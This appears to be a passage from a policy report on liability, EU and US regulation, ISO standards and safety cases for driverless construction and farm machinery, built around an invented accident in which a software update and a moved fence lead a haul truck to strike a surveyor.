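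The general duty clause may also become narrower. Jenner & Block's *OSHA's Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape* describes a July 2025 proposal to stop enforcing the clause against known hazards that are inseparable from the nature of a professional activity. Hauling soil would be unlikely to qualify for that exemption, because contractors can do it without letting people walk among the trucks.

In the United States, OSHA penalises employers rather than individual workers such as supervisors. In Britain, section 7 of the 1974 Act requires employees to take reasonable care of themselves and others, and HSE can prosecute a supervisor who does not.

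### California's operator at the controls

California has gone further by requiring a person to be physically present, though only on farms. *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*, a California Department of Industrial Relations rule dating from the 1970s, requires self-propelled equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator can stand elsewhere on the machine if suitable controls are there. If a furrow guides the machine, the operator may be on the ground, but must stay within 10 feet of the controls and have a good view, and the machine may not exceed 2 mph.

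These limits make human intervention realistic. At 2 mph (0.9 m/s), a machine travels about 5 m in the 5.5 seconds the supervisor had in the earlier stopping-distance example, compared with 27.5 m for the truck at full speed. An inspector can see at once whether anyone is at the controls, without analysing any software. But the operator may still be inattentive, and riding on a tractor exposes a person to rollovers and pesticides.

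Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, told the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board that the rule covers self-driving tractors even though it does not mention them. A later memo allows the tractors to work where nobody is in the danger zone, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*.

The board, which writes the state's safety rules, has denied two petitions to change this one, filed in 2019 and 2021. An advisory committee then met three times, most recently in August 2025. Agri-Pulse reports that staff offered four options: allow only light, slow machines near people; require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing; approve each machine before sale; or make no new rule. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the board had not given formal notice of any change by 31 August 2026. The operator requirement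 therefore remained in force.

The debate has stalled partly for lack of evidence. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted safety data from California farms, but growers could not collect it under the existing rule. This slightly overstates the restriction, because companies can apply for an experimental exemption. The board had planned to learn from the exemption granted to Monarch Tractor, but Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025. Tests in empty fields can show whether a tractor keeps to its route, but they provide little evidence of how it behaves around a crew.

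### Suing for an injury

An injured person who claims negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the injury. In Britain, a breach of the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 does not by itself give the injured person a right to sue. A contractor's conviction would still help the claimant, because a civil court in England would presume that the contractor committed the offence unless the contractor proved otherwise. The claimant normally has three years to start proceedings.

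Charlotte Dowson, a solicitor writing in the British magazine Building, argues that the user of an AI system is currently less likely to be at fault than its manufacturer. Her argument is plausible if a machine fails while the contractor is following the instructions, but much less plausible if the contractor has opened a gap in the fence.

Dowson also warns that foreseeability is harder to establish when a system is far removed from human decisions. This difficulty should not be exaggerated, because English courts generally require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happened, and anyone who runs trucks near people can foresee a collision.

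American workers usually receive workers' compensation from their employer's insurance without proving fault. In return, they generally cannot sue that employer for negligence. An injured surveyor would therefore seek damages from other companies, such as the principal contractor or the truck's manufacturer. She could bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer for a defective design or inadequate warnings.

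AWCI Construction Dimensions describes a hypothetical case in which an autonomous hauler misreads a worker's path and hits him. The worker sues the contractor, and the site owner is also sued. When the contractor seeks reimbursement from the manufacturer, the manufacturer replies that nobody separated people from vehicles or gave the machine an up-to-date site plan, and points to the disclaimers in its contract. The insurers refuse to pay, and the litigation lasts for years. Neither this article nor Dowson's cites a decided case about an autonomous site machine, so both rely on general law.

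### Contracts and insurance

Contracts often determine which company bears the cost. A supplier's standard terms may limit its liability to the software fees and disclaim the system's fitness for safety-critical construction. AWCI Construction Dimensions says contractors often overlook these terms. It advises them to negotiate higher liability limits and to specify who chose the technology, who may operate it and who is responsible for a software failure or bad input data.

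Under English law, a business cannot use a contract term to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but companies can agree which of them will ultimately pay. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), the negligent driver of a hired excavator killed a man at a quarry. The hire company had to compensate the man's widow, but the Court of Appeal allowed it to recover the money from the customer because the hire contract made the customer responsible for the driver's negligence. A hire company that supplies software instead of a driver needs a clause that covers software, or the parties may end up in court over what the old wording means.

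Suppose the surveyor's damages are £300,000 and a court considers the principal contractor 50% responsible, the supplier 40% and the hirer 10%. In England she can usually collect the whole sum from any one of them. If she chooses the contractor, it can normally recover £120,000 from the supplier and £30,000 from the hirer. But if the contractor accepted software terms that cap the supplier's contribution at £40,000, it bears £230,000 itself instead of £150,000. The surveyor still receives £300,000, as long as the contractor or its insurer can pay.

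AWCI Construction Dimensions also recommends clauses stating that AI output only supplements human judgement. This is reasonable for a draft schedule that a manager has time to read. But if such a clause covered a moving truck, it could make a supervisor responsible on paper for a decision that nobody could make in time.

Construction companies commonly hold separate policies for injuries, professional mistakes and cyber incidents, but AWCI Construction Dimensions points out that insurers wrote none of them specifically for construction AI. An injury caused by faulty software could go uncovered if the liability policy excludes software failures and the cyber policy excludes injuries. The magazine recommends requiring suppliers to carry their own technology insurance, because a supplier's promise to reimburse the contractor is worth little if the supplier has no money.

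### Proving what the software did

To show why the truck kept moving, the surveyor's lawyers would need its sensor data, the software version, the map it was using and any alerts it sent. They would also need the supplier's record of the update and the supervisor's screen history. Much of this may be stored on the supplier's servers, where routine deletion could destroy it before anyone asks for it.

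A partial record can mislead lawyers about the cause of an incident. The log entry "uncertain object, speed reduced" could suggest that the truck behaved correctly, unless they also know that the previous software version would have stopped the truck. A photograph of the site taken after the fence was replaced would hide the fence's part in the incident. AWCI Construction Dimensions therefore recommends contracts that require companies to preserve logs, alerts and update records and to cooperate after an incident.

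English courts can order a likely defendant to disclose documents before a claim begins, but the surveyor must know enough to ask for the right ones. Her claim against the principal contractor is easier because she doesn't need to know anything about the software. She can prove, perhaps with a witness and a dated photograph, that the site manager moved the fence while the trucks were running.

### The surveyor's case in Britain

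Suppose the accident happened in England, the principal contractor employs both the site manager and the supervisor, and the supplier is British.

The principal contractor would face the greatest liability. It failed to keep people apart from the trucks, and it could have prevented the danger cheaply by halting them until the map was correct. As the site manager's employer, it would also be liable for his negligence. Its defence would be much stronger if a subcontractor had secretly moved the fence minutes earlier, despite a clear rule and regular checks. Not knowing about the update helps it little, because the gap in the fence was dangerous even with the old software.

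The site manager could face prosecution under section 7 for failing to take reasonable care. The case against him would be weaker if he had asked the supervisor to stop the trucks and been mistakenly told that they had stopped.

Section 6 is the main provision for suppliers. It requires those who design, manufacture or supply equipment for use at work to make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, give users adequate safety information, and revise that information when they learn of a serious risk. Parliament wrote this long before suppliers could change a truck overnight with a software update, and a lawyer might dispute whether an update alone counts as equipment. Section 3 avoids this problem because it covers how the supplier runs its business, which includes sending updates.

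The supplier knew that its trucks would now keep moving towards what might be people, and a note to the hirer was a weak precaution. It would be in a better position if it had kept the old behaviour until the site confirmed it had received the warning. Section 6 also lets a supplier rely, within reason, on a customer's written promise to take specified safety steps. If the contractor had promised in writing to keep the zone closed and report every fence change, the supplier could argue that the promise reduced its duty.

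Section 6 also applies to the equipment hirer, because the Act counts hiring out as supply. The hirer received safety information about its trucks and did not pass it on. That failure would be easier to excuse if the supplier had put the information in a long list of minor corrections, though the supplier would then be more at fault.

The subcontractor had to give the surveyor the information and instruction she needed. It probably met this duty if she had attended the site induction and nobody had told the subcontractor about the fence. If the site manager had announced the change at the morning meeting and her foreman had forgotten to tell her, the subcontractor could share the liability. Her compensation would fall only if she had been careless, for example by ignoring a warning sign.

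The supervisor has the strongest defence, having been busy with a halted truck and unaware of either change. That defence would be weaker if the supervisor had been watching a film on a phone or had ignored an alert about the surveyor. Even then, the employer would have to explain why the surveyor's safety depended entirely on one person's attention.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

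The surveyor's claim against the supplier would differ in an EU country. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is unclear whether software alone counts as a product. The Act also gives producers a defence if the defect did not exist when they supplied the product, so it is poorly suited to a truck that was safe when sold but became dangerous after an update.

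Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, addresses both problems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates within its control, or by its failure to provide an update needed for safety. The supplier could not defend itself by showing that the truck was safe when sold.

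The surveyor would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. But once she presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court could order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the supplier refused, the court would presume that the product was defective unless the supplier proved otherwise. A similar presumption could apply if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and she showed that a defect was likely.

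The site manager's carelessness would not reduce what the supplier owed her, and the supplier could not limit its liability to her by contract. The Directive would not normally make the contractor liable for using the truck, so a claim about the fence would still fall under national negligence or workplace injury law.

Disputes over which rules apply to a truck could continue for years. Trucks already on the market by 9 December generally stay under the older rules, which date from 1985. However, the Directive treats a product as newly placed on the market if it is substantially modified, including by software. An update that makes a truck less likely to stop for people might count as a substantial modification if it increases the risk in a way the manufacturer's original assessment did not cover.

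### Missing duties and duties that are hard to enforce

A duty is missing if the full facts would show that no company broke a rule. An existing duty is hard to enforce if the full facts would show a breach, but the victim or regulator cannot obtain them or cannot reach the company responsible. These problems need different remedies, because better logs cannot create a missing duty, and a new duty may achieve little if the evidence is lost.

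| Situation | Is there a duty? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A British supplier makes trucks less ready to stop | Yes, under the 1974 Act | Evidence about the update is in the supplier's hands |
| An American supplier with no workers on site does the same | Probably not under the general duty clause, though product liability may apply | No robotics standard |
| A British contractor gives one supervisor too many trucks | Yes, but with no fixed limit | Showing that the number was unreasonable |
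| A driverless tractor works beside a crew in California | Yes, because an operator must be at the controls | Little, once an inspector sees it |
| A driverless excavator works beside a crew in California | Not under the farm rule | Other safety rules must cover the danger |

In Britain, HSE would find it much harder to prosecute a supplier based abroad than the contractor on site. Regulators may also fail to notice a pattern of accidents. Agri-Pulse reports that California's advisory committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary ones. HSE plans to consult in 2026/27 on changes to Britain's accident-reporting rules. Adding a box to the form to record whether a machine was driving itself would cost very little and would let inspectors count these accidents.

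## Safety rules and standards for autonomous machines

The duties in the surveyor's case apply once the trucks are at work. Before a machine can be sold, its manufacturer has to show that it is safe enough. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will set the rules for this from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive that assumes a driver or operator controls the machine's movements.

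The Regulation sets out what a machine must achieve, and technical standards describe ways of achieving it. Standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal as a "harmonised" standard, the law presumes that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without a harmonised standard, the manufacturer has to find its own way to prove, for example, that a truck recognises people reliably enough.

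### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment, setting the limits of the machine's use, including foreseeable misuse, identifying the hazards, and estimating how likely and how severe an injury would be. For an autonomous machine, the manufacturer must also consider hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in intended ways.

It then has to reduce the risks in a fixed order, first through safer design, then through protective devices, and last through information for users. In the invented accident, the supplier's note to the equipment hirer belongs to the last and weakest category.

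Several requirements address the limits of human supervision. When designing the operator's work, the manufacturer must take into account the need to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A manufacturer therefore could not cite the supervisor's stop button to justify a truck that often fails to detect people.

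The loss or return of a network connection must not create a hazard, as it did at Goonyella when a truck reversed into an excavator. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stop only if this does not create a hazardous situation. In Europe, Built Robotics' excavator could thus resume digging without a person confirming that the area is clear, provided the manufacturer could show that the software can detect when everyone has left.

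The manufacturer records all this in technical documentation, which it must keep for at least ten years. Authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance. Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the machine's compliance, and attaches the CE mark.

### Who checks the manufacturer's work

For most machines, nobody outside the company has to check the assessment before sale. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions, some of which require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state.

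| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Machine not listed in Annex I, such as an excavator | The manufacturer |
| Part B, including separately sold devices that detect people | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Part A, including safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" | Always a notified body |

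A driverless excavator joins the list only if its safety software is "self-evolving", a term the Regulation does not define. On a narrow reading, it means software that keeps learning after sale. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* favours a broader reading, under which the term may include a model whose parameters are fixed after training, if the training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Most AI systems in use have fixed parameters (Intertek, 2025), so the broad reading would send many more products to a notified body.

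Intertek, a testing company, would gain work from the broad reading. The Regulation's references to an "intended evolution" of behaviour and to a "learning phase" fit the narrow reading better. There is still a good practical case for the broad reading, because a detector that has stopped learning can mistake a person for soil just as one that is still learning can.

The narrow reading would also produce an odd result. A person detector sold separately is in Part B and needs outside assessment unless standards fully cover it, but the same detector would apparently not be listed if an excavator manufacturer developed it for its own machines.

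The European Commission is preparing a guide to applying the Machinery Regulation, which could help but will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the parts on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished.

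The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm that when a manufacturer builds a self-evolving system into a machine, the notified body assesses that system, not the whole machine. The body could therefore approve a truck's person detector without checking whether the truck's brakes can stop it within the detector's range.

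Standards are not ready either. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, reports a review of around 670 existing standards. The Commission plans to restrict their legal effect where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. Until standards cover these requirements, makers of Part B products that contain AI may need a notified body.

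The Commission can add driverless machines to Annex I. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing new technology are uncertain. Both examples arguably apply to driverless excavators, but the accident data needed to judge their risk are poor. A study for the Commission has had to work with inconsistent national figures, and participants at the April meeting wanted the study to establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident.

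### What the machine must record

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires control systems to keep two kinds of record.

| | Intervention and software log | Decision log |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Data "generated in relation to an intervention", and versions of safety software uploaded after sale or first use | Data on "the safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems |
| Machines | All machines within the section's scope | Those with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic, designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy |
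| Retention | Five years after the upload | One year after collection |
| Purpose | "Exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine, at an authority's reasoned request | The same |

In the surveyor's case, the software log would show that a new version reached the truck the night before the accident. The decision log could show why the truck kept moving, but the supplier might argue that its trucks don't have to keep one because their software did not learn after sale.

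If they do, the data could disappear after a year, although an injured person in England normally has three years to sue. The word "exclusively" also means neither she nor the contractor can use this section to demand the data. A court might order disclosure under the new Product Liability Directive, but lawyers could dispute whether the purpose limit prevents that.

The log may also contain little about human oversight. Section 1.1.9, on protection against tampering, uses "intervention" for changes to a machine's hardware or software. If the word means the same in section 1.2.1, the log does not have to show when a supervisor pressed stop.

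The Regulation also does not specify how detailed the decision log must be. If a truck works 2,500 hours a year and saves ten one-kilobyte records of its decisions every second, the log grows by 90 gigabytes a year, which is easy to store. Video from four cameras at 5 megabits per second each would take 22.5 terabytes over the same period. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep the entry "uncertain object" and discard the video that would show whether the object was a person.

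One requirement that could help before an accident is that the machine must be able to identify its installed safety software at all times, in an easily accessible form. A supervisor who checked the version number each morning would have noticed the overnight update. They would not have learned from the number alone that the trucks no longer stopped for uncertain objects, but they would have had good reason to call the supplier.

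### Why machinery left the AI Act's main regime

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply directly to certain safety systems in machinery. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different section of the Act's Annex I, so few of the Act's provisions now apply directly to those systems.

In their place, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

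The argument for the change is that it simplifies the rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a vision system that detects people could fall under both laws. Its manufacturer might then have had to assess it twice, once as AI and once as part of a machine. Putting the requirements in one law should avoid this without reducing protection. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* likewise describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped.

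The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) disagrees, arguing in Social Europe that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication and that workers now face two years of uncertainty while the Commission writes replacement rules. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a colleague, with no record to help the driver or a safety representative find out why.

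The complaint about a two-year gap is only partly fair. The same Omnibus postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so keeping machinery under them would not have protected anyone sooner. The Machinery Regulation also has some AI rules, including the decision log. But ETUC's forklift driver could not demand that log, because only an authority can.

ETUC's argument about certainty is more convincing. Lawmakers had already adopted the AI Act's requirements, while their replacements depend on the Commission finishing its work. The European Parliament or the Council can then block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if either asks for more time. A late objection could leave no new requirements in force by the deadline.

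ETUC also worries that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as its forklift brake. Under the Omnibus, software intended solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not count as performing a safety function. An emergency brake still qualifies because its purpose is to prevent injury, and the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people. A greater danger is that the future requirements cover only AI in products that need third-party assessment. If "self-evolving" has its narrow meaning, they might not cover a detector with fixed parameters in a self-assessed excavator.

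The provisions to be carried over also leave out Article 26, which covers the contractor's duty to train and support the people who oversee a system. For AI safety systems in machinery, that duty will have to come from workplace safety law.

| Date | Rules for AI safety systems in a new machine |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with its outside assessments and logs |
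| By 2 August 2028 | The same Regulation, with the added AI requirements |

In the meantime, manufacturers that follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act are presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This presumption applies only once those standards exist, and delays in producing them were one reason for postponing the Act's requirements. ETUC adds that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

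### ISO 17757: the machine and its surroundings

The main published standard for autonomous earth-moving machines is ISO 17757 (ISO, 2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. It covers the safety of the machine, its hardware and software, and the infrastructure it depends on, and gives guidance on using the whole system safely throughout its life.

ISO 17757's breadth suits construction, where a truck with perfect brakes is still dangerous if its map is wrong. The standard does not cover remote control, which falls under ISO 15817. If a supervisor takes remote control of an autonomous excavator to free its bucket, the manufacturer needs both standards. ISO 17757 also excludes single automated features unless they are part of an autonomous system.

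### ISO 19014: when parts fail

ISO 19014 covers how reliable a control system must be if its failure could injure someone. A draft revision of part 1 sets out the method (ISO, 2025). The manufacturer lists each control system, such as the brakes or steering, and the ways it could fail, then rates each failure on three scales.

Severity runs from S0, an injury that needs only first aid, to S3, a death. Exposure is the proportion of time that people are in danger if the system fails:

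Exposure = share of time in this kind of work × share of that work in which the failure would be hazardous × share of that hazardous time in which someone is present

Suppose a truck spends 90% of its time hauling, a brake failure would be hazardous for 20% of that time, and somebody is in the danger area for 5% of the hazardous time. Exposure is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.9%, which falls in the lowest class, E0. If moving a fence lets more people through, so that somebody is in the danger area for 10% of the hazardous time, exposure doubles to 1.8% and falls in the next class, E1. Class E2 starts at 10% exposure.

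The third scale, controllability, measures whether people can avoid the harm "through the timely reactions of the operator". It depends on whether the operator has another control, knows about the danger and can react in time.

| Score | Ability to react | Example when the brakes fail |
|---|---|---|
| AR3 | In time, with a natural response and a hand or foot already on the control | Steering around the hazard |
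| AR2 | In time, with a natural response, after moving a hand or foot | Applying the parking brake |
| AR1 | In time, but with an unnatural response | Lowering the bucket or blade to the ground |
| AR0 | Too late, whatever other system is available | None |

Severity, exposure and controllability together determine the required performance level, from "a" to "e", or only ordinary quality management if the risk is low enough. A capable operator can therefore lower the reliability required of the machine.

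That allowance largely disappears when the cab is empty. A driver feels a brake failure at once and can steer away, but a supervisor of four trucks may not know until they notice the right screen. In the earlier stopping-distance example, the supervisor's command came too late for a surveyor 20 metres ahead of a truck at full speed. The supervisor therefore scores AR0, and controllability should fall to C3, "no controllability". The brakes then need a higher performance level unless they already have the highest. A manufacturer that reused the scores from the manned version would be wrongly assuming that a driver is in the cab.

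Removing the driver can also lower a requirement, because the method does not count damage to property. For example, if a steering failure could only send a driverless truck down an empty slope, nobody would be hurt.

An alternative control does not count in this calculation if the same failure would disable it, as with a remote stop that uses the truck's failed radio link. An independent automatic brake ought to count, but the draft is unclear about how much. It defines controllability by the operator's reactions, though its description of AR0 refers to a response by "the operator or system".

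Warnings receive no performance level, because an indicator does not control the machine. iTeh's *ISO/TC 127/SC 2/WG 24*, a catalogue of related parts of the standard, shows that the part on hardware also excludes cameras and radar that do not affect the machine's motion. A tablet that warns an excavator driver about a person nearby therefore falls outside that part, even if the driver relies on the warning.

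### ISO 6135 and ISO 25366: when nothing is broken

A machine can also kill someone when every part works as designed. For example, the camera may be clean and the computer and brakes working, but the software classifies a worker in a dusty jacket as a heap of soil. Engineers call the absence of unreasonable risk from such weaknesses in the design "safety of the intended functionality".

Duplicate components protect much less against detection errors than against hardware failures. If each of two independent brake circuits fails once in 1,000 uses, both fail together about once in a million. But if one copy of the detection software misidentifies a dusty jacket, a second copy will probably make the same mistake.

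ISO 6135, which is still a committee draft, will set out principles for designing and testing earth-moving machines to guard against this kind of harm, and for keeping them safe in operation. It will cover all levels of automation from 1 to 5 and include reasonably foreseeable misuse. It will also apply when somebody adapts an existing system for conditions its designers did not envisage, such as moving a quarry truck's software to a city site.

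ISO 25366 is at an even earlier stage, as a working draft. According to ISO, it will use recognised human-factors techniques to assess automated systems that replace or enhance an operator's performance, including systems developed under ISO 6135. In principle, an assessor could judge the software on tasks a driver used to perform, such as noticing a person and responding in time. This would usefully test the claim that a machine can work without a driver, but it would not by itself show that one supervisor can oversee four machines.

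### The surveyor's accident under the standards

If a loose cable had cut off the truck's camera just before the collision, ISO 19014 would apply because the cause would have been a fault. If the camera had worked but the software had mistaken the surveyor for soil, ISO 6135 would apply instead.

In the accident as described, no component failed. The sensors registered an uncertain object and the software slowed the truck, as the supplier intended. Brakes of the highest performance level would have made no difference, because the software never commanded a stop. The weakness was in the supplier's rule, so this part of the accident falls under ISO 6135.

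ISO 19014 is still partly relevant because its draft requires a new analysis when a later decision changes the basis of an earlier one. If the original analysis assumed the trucks would stop for uncertain objects, the overnight update should have prompted a new one.

| Standard | What it would examine in the accident | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 17757 | Whether the trucks, map and fenced zone worked safely as one system | Published in 2019, confirmed in 2024 |
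| ISO 19014 | Whether the brakes, steering and stop controls were reliable enough | Published, with part 1 under revision |
| ISO 6135 | Whether slowing for an uncertain object was a safe response | Committee draft |
| ISO 25366 | Whether the software noticed and responded to people well enough to replace a driver | Working draft |

The Machinery Regulation covers both sides of this division, requiring that neither faults nor errors in a control system's logic lead to hazardous situations. A regulator could therefore object to the update without first deciding which standard covers it. However, the manufacturer has much more published guidance on broken parts than on working software that makes wrong decisions.

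### What the rules leave uncovered

Machines that learn while they work face the strictest legal process and have the least guidance from standards. Under the Regulation, a notified body must assess their self-evolving safety systems, and manufacturers must prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. A truck that gradually learned to ignore objects that might be people would break that rule. But ISO 6135 will exclude machines that learn after development, so it will not give the notified body an agreed method for testing them.

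A manufacturer can avoid this difficulty by collecting data on site, retraining the software elsewhere and releasing a tested version as an update. However, the Regulation's rules on "substantial modification" apply only to changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so they don't cover a planned update even if it makes a truck less likely to stop. The manufacturer must still correct a machine that no longer complies, but it is also the first to judge whether the machine complies.

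A company that retrofits a machine it did not build takes on the manufacturer's duties if the modification is substantial. A modification is substantial only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and requires either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. Fitting a self-driving kit to an ordinary excavator would probably qualify, so a European contractor that installed one itself could become the legal manufacturer of a driverless excavator. The assessment required of a manufacturer would take longer than the same-day conversion that Bedrock Robotics advertises. If the excavator's original manufacturer had planned for the kit, the change might not count as substantial.

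ISO 19014 does not apply to machines made before its publication, and ISO 6135 will have the same limit. An installer who fits a new kit to a ten-year-old excavator could therefore have full legal duties but no standard written for the combination.

In a mixed fleet, responsibility for assessing the risks between machines depends on who connects them. The Regulation treats machines that are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole as one machine. Their manufacturer must assess the risks between them, and a stop command must be able to halt related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. But if a contractor hires trucks from one company and an excavator from another, and they only share a road, neither manufacturer has to assess that combination. If the contractor links them with its own fleet software, it may have created a new machine for its own use and become the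 manufacturer.

Trucks lawfully placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 can stay in circulation under the old directive. A hire company that buys driverless trucks in 2026 could therefore still be renting them out in 2036 without the new decision log. A contractor that wants the log will have to ask for it in the hire contract.

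## Safety cases and site procedures

A manufacturer can meet every requirement for selling a driverless truck without knowing where the truck will work. Someone on the construction site still has to decide whether four of these trucks may haul soil past its crane, fences and visitors, and has to reconsider whenever the site changes. A safety case sets out the reasons for accepting the operation in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Site procedures specify who may change the conditions the argument relies on.

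### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim. For the trucks in the invented accident, the claim could be that they can haul soil between the excavation and the stockpile without unacceptable risk to anyone on the site. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the argument breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What makes the evidence out of date |
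|---|---|---|
| People stay out of the zone | Fence inspections, and an induction for everyone on site | Someone moves the fence |
| The trucks stay inside the zone | A survey comparing the digital map with the ground | Someone moves the fence or edits the map |
| A truck stops for anyone who gets in | Trials with dummies at working speed, including in dust and rain | The supplier changes the software |
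| The supervisor can stop a truck that behaves oddly | Timed trials during normal work | The contractor adds trucks or changes the alerts |

By the time the surveyor crossed the strip, the moved fence had undermined the first two claims and the update had undermined the third, but the document would have looked as convincing as the day before. A contractor can reduce this danger by listing the changes that invalidate each piece of evidence, as in the last column, and keeping the trucks parked after any such change until someone has replaced the evidence.

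The University of York publishes guidance on writing safety cases for autonomous systems. Its AMLAS method, from 2021, covers machine learning components such as a person detector. It requires evidence about the training data, the trained model and how the model behaves once installed. SACE, from 2022, covers the whole system in its surroundings. It begins with the operating context and has a separate stage for what the system does outside that context. A supplier could use AMLAS to argue that its software recognises people in dusty jackets, but only a safety case for the whole site would cover trucks working on the wrong side of a fence.

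The supplier and the contractor therefore each have to write part of the case. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice for mines and quarries from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, divides the work between "system builders" and "system operators". Builders should tell operators which risks remain in the machine and how to keep its safety functions working. Operators should assess the risks of their own site, write the procedures, train people and seek advice if anyone modifies the system after commissioning. The code allows the parties to divide the roles differently, as long as they define and agree on them.

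### Finding the dangers with STPA

A safety case contains no claim about a danger that its writers overlooked. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helps analysts find dangers by treating safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, gives commands to a machine and receives information back. Analysts examine how a command could lead to harm even if every part works.

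SafeAI, a Californian start-up, fits self-driving kits to existing construction and mining vehicles. In *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment* (2024), its employees Brosque and Halder applied STPA to one driverless haul truck at the company's test quarry. They began with the truck's job and its operational design domain: a geofenced private area with loose gravel, slopes under 15 degrees, work between 8 am and 5 pm, and a speed limit of 15 mph (24 km/h). The domain also assumes that nobody is in the truck's path in autonomous mode, so the site has to keep people out.

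They then listed the losses they wanted to avoid: damage to the truck, people, other objects or the environment, and coming dangerously close to any of these. Counting close calls as losses is sensible because it lets a company act before anyone gets hurt. In their worked example, the hazard is a truck that does not stop for an obstacle on the haul road.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or end it too soon or too late. For a truck's stop command, Brosque and Halder considered a truck that does not stop, accelerates, stops too late or applies the wrong brake. They traced the failure to stop to the perception software, which might have failed to look for moving objects, identify one or register its position.

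Each unsafe command and each cause produces a requirement. At the first level, the truck must keep at least 20 m from other vehicles and obstacles. At the second level, the perception software must identify objects in the path at 40 to 80 m, and the truck must begin a normal stop 20 m from an obstacle.

Those two levels contradict each other. A truck that begins to stop 20 m from an obstacle cannot also stay 20 m away from it. At 15 mph, with the braking rate from the earlier stopping-distance example, it would travel another 11 m and come to rest about 9 m from the obstacle. Writing requirements in linked levels lets a reader find such a mistake, but the mistake also shows that following the method does not guarantee correct requirements.

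### The supervisor as a controller

Brosque and Halder write that STPA keeps requirements traceable "including the human-in-the-loop analysis", and they list remote operators among the people who deal with the truck. But their worked example covers only the software. The same four questions can also be asked about the supervisor in the invented accident, who gives stop and start commands, receives information from screens, and acts on a belief about what the trucks will do.

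| How the supervisor's command goes wrong | Result | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop command | The truck reaches the surveyor | The screens give no alert for an uncertain object | The truck stops for uncertain objects and asks the supervisor |
| A stop command in a harmful place | A truck halts in the path of another | The screen does not show where stopping is unsafe | One button halts every truck on that road |
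| A stop command that comes too late | The truck stops beyond the surveyor | The supervisor is dealing with another truck | The truck brakes without waiting for a person |
| A stop that ends too soon | The truck moves while the surveyor is beside it | The cameras do not cover that side | Someone on the ground checks before a restart |

This analysis can also set a minimum distance for the alert. A supervisor who needs 5.5 seconds to react would need about 48 m to stop SafeAI's truck from 15 mph, so an alert at 80 m would leave enough room but one at 40 m would come too late. A requirement to detect objects somewhere between 40 and 80 m is therefore adequate for the truck's own brakes but not for a supervisor.

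The site manager and the supplier are controllers too. The site manager gave a command in the wrong order by moving the fence before anyone had corrected the map. The supplier sent an update while the site still relied on the old behaviour. Analysts using STPA can find these mistakes, which a search for broken parts would miss, but only if they include the site manager and the supplier in their diagram of the system.

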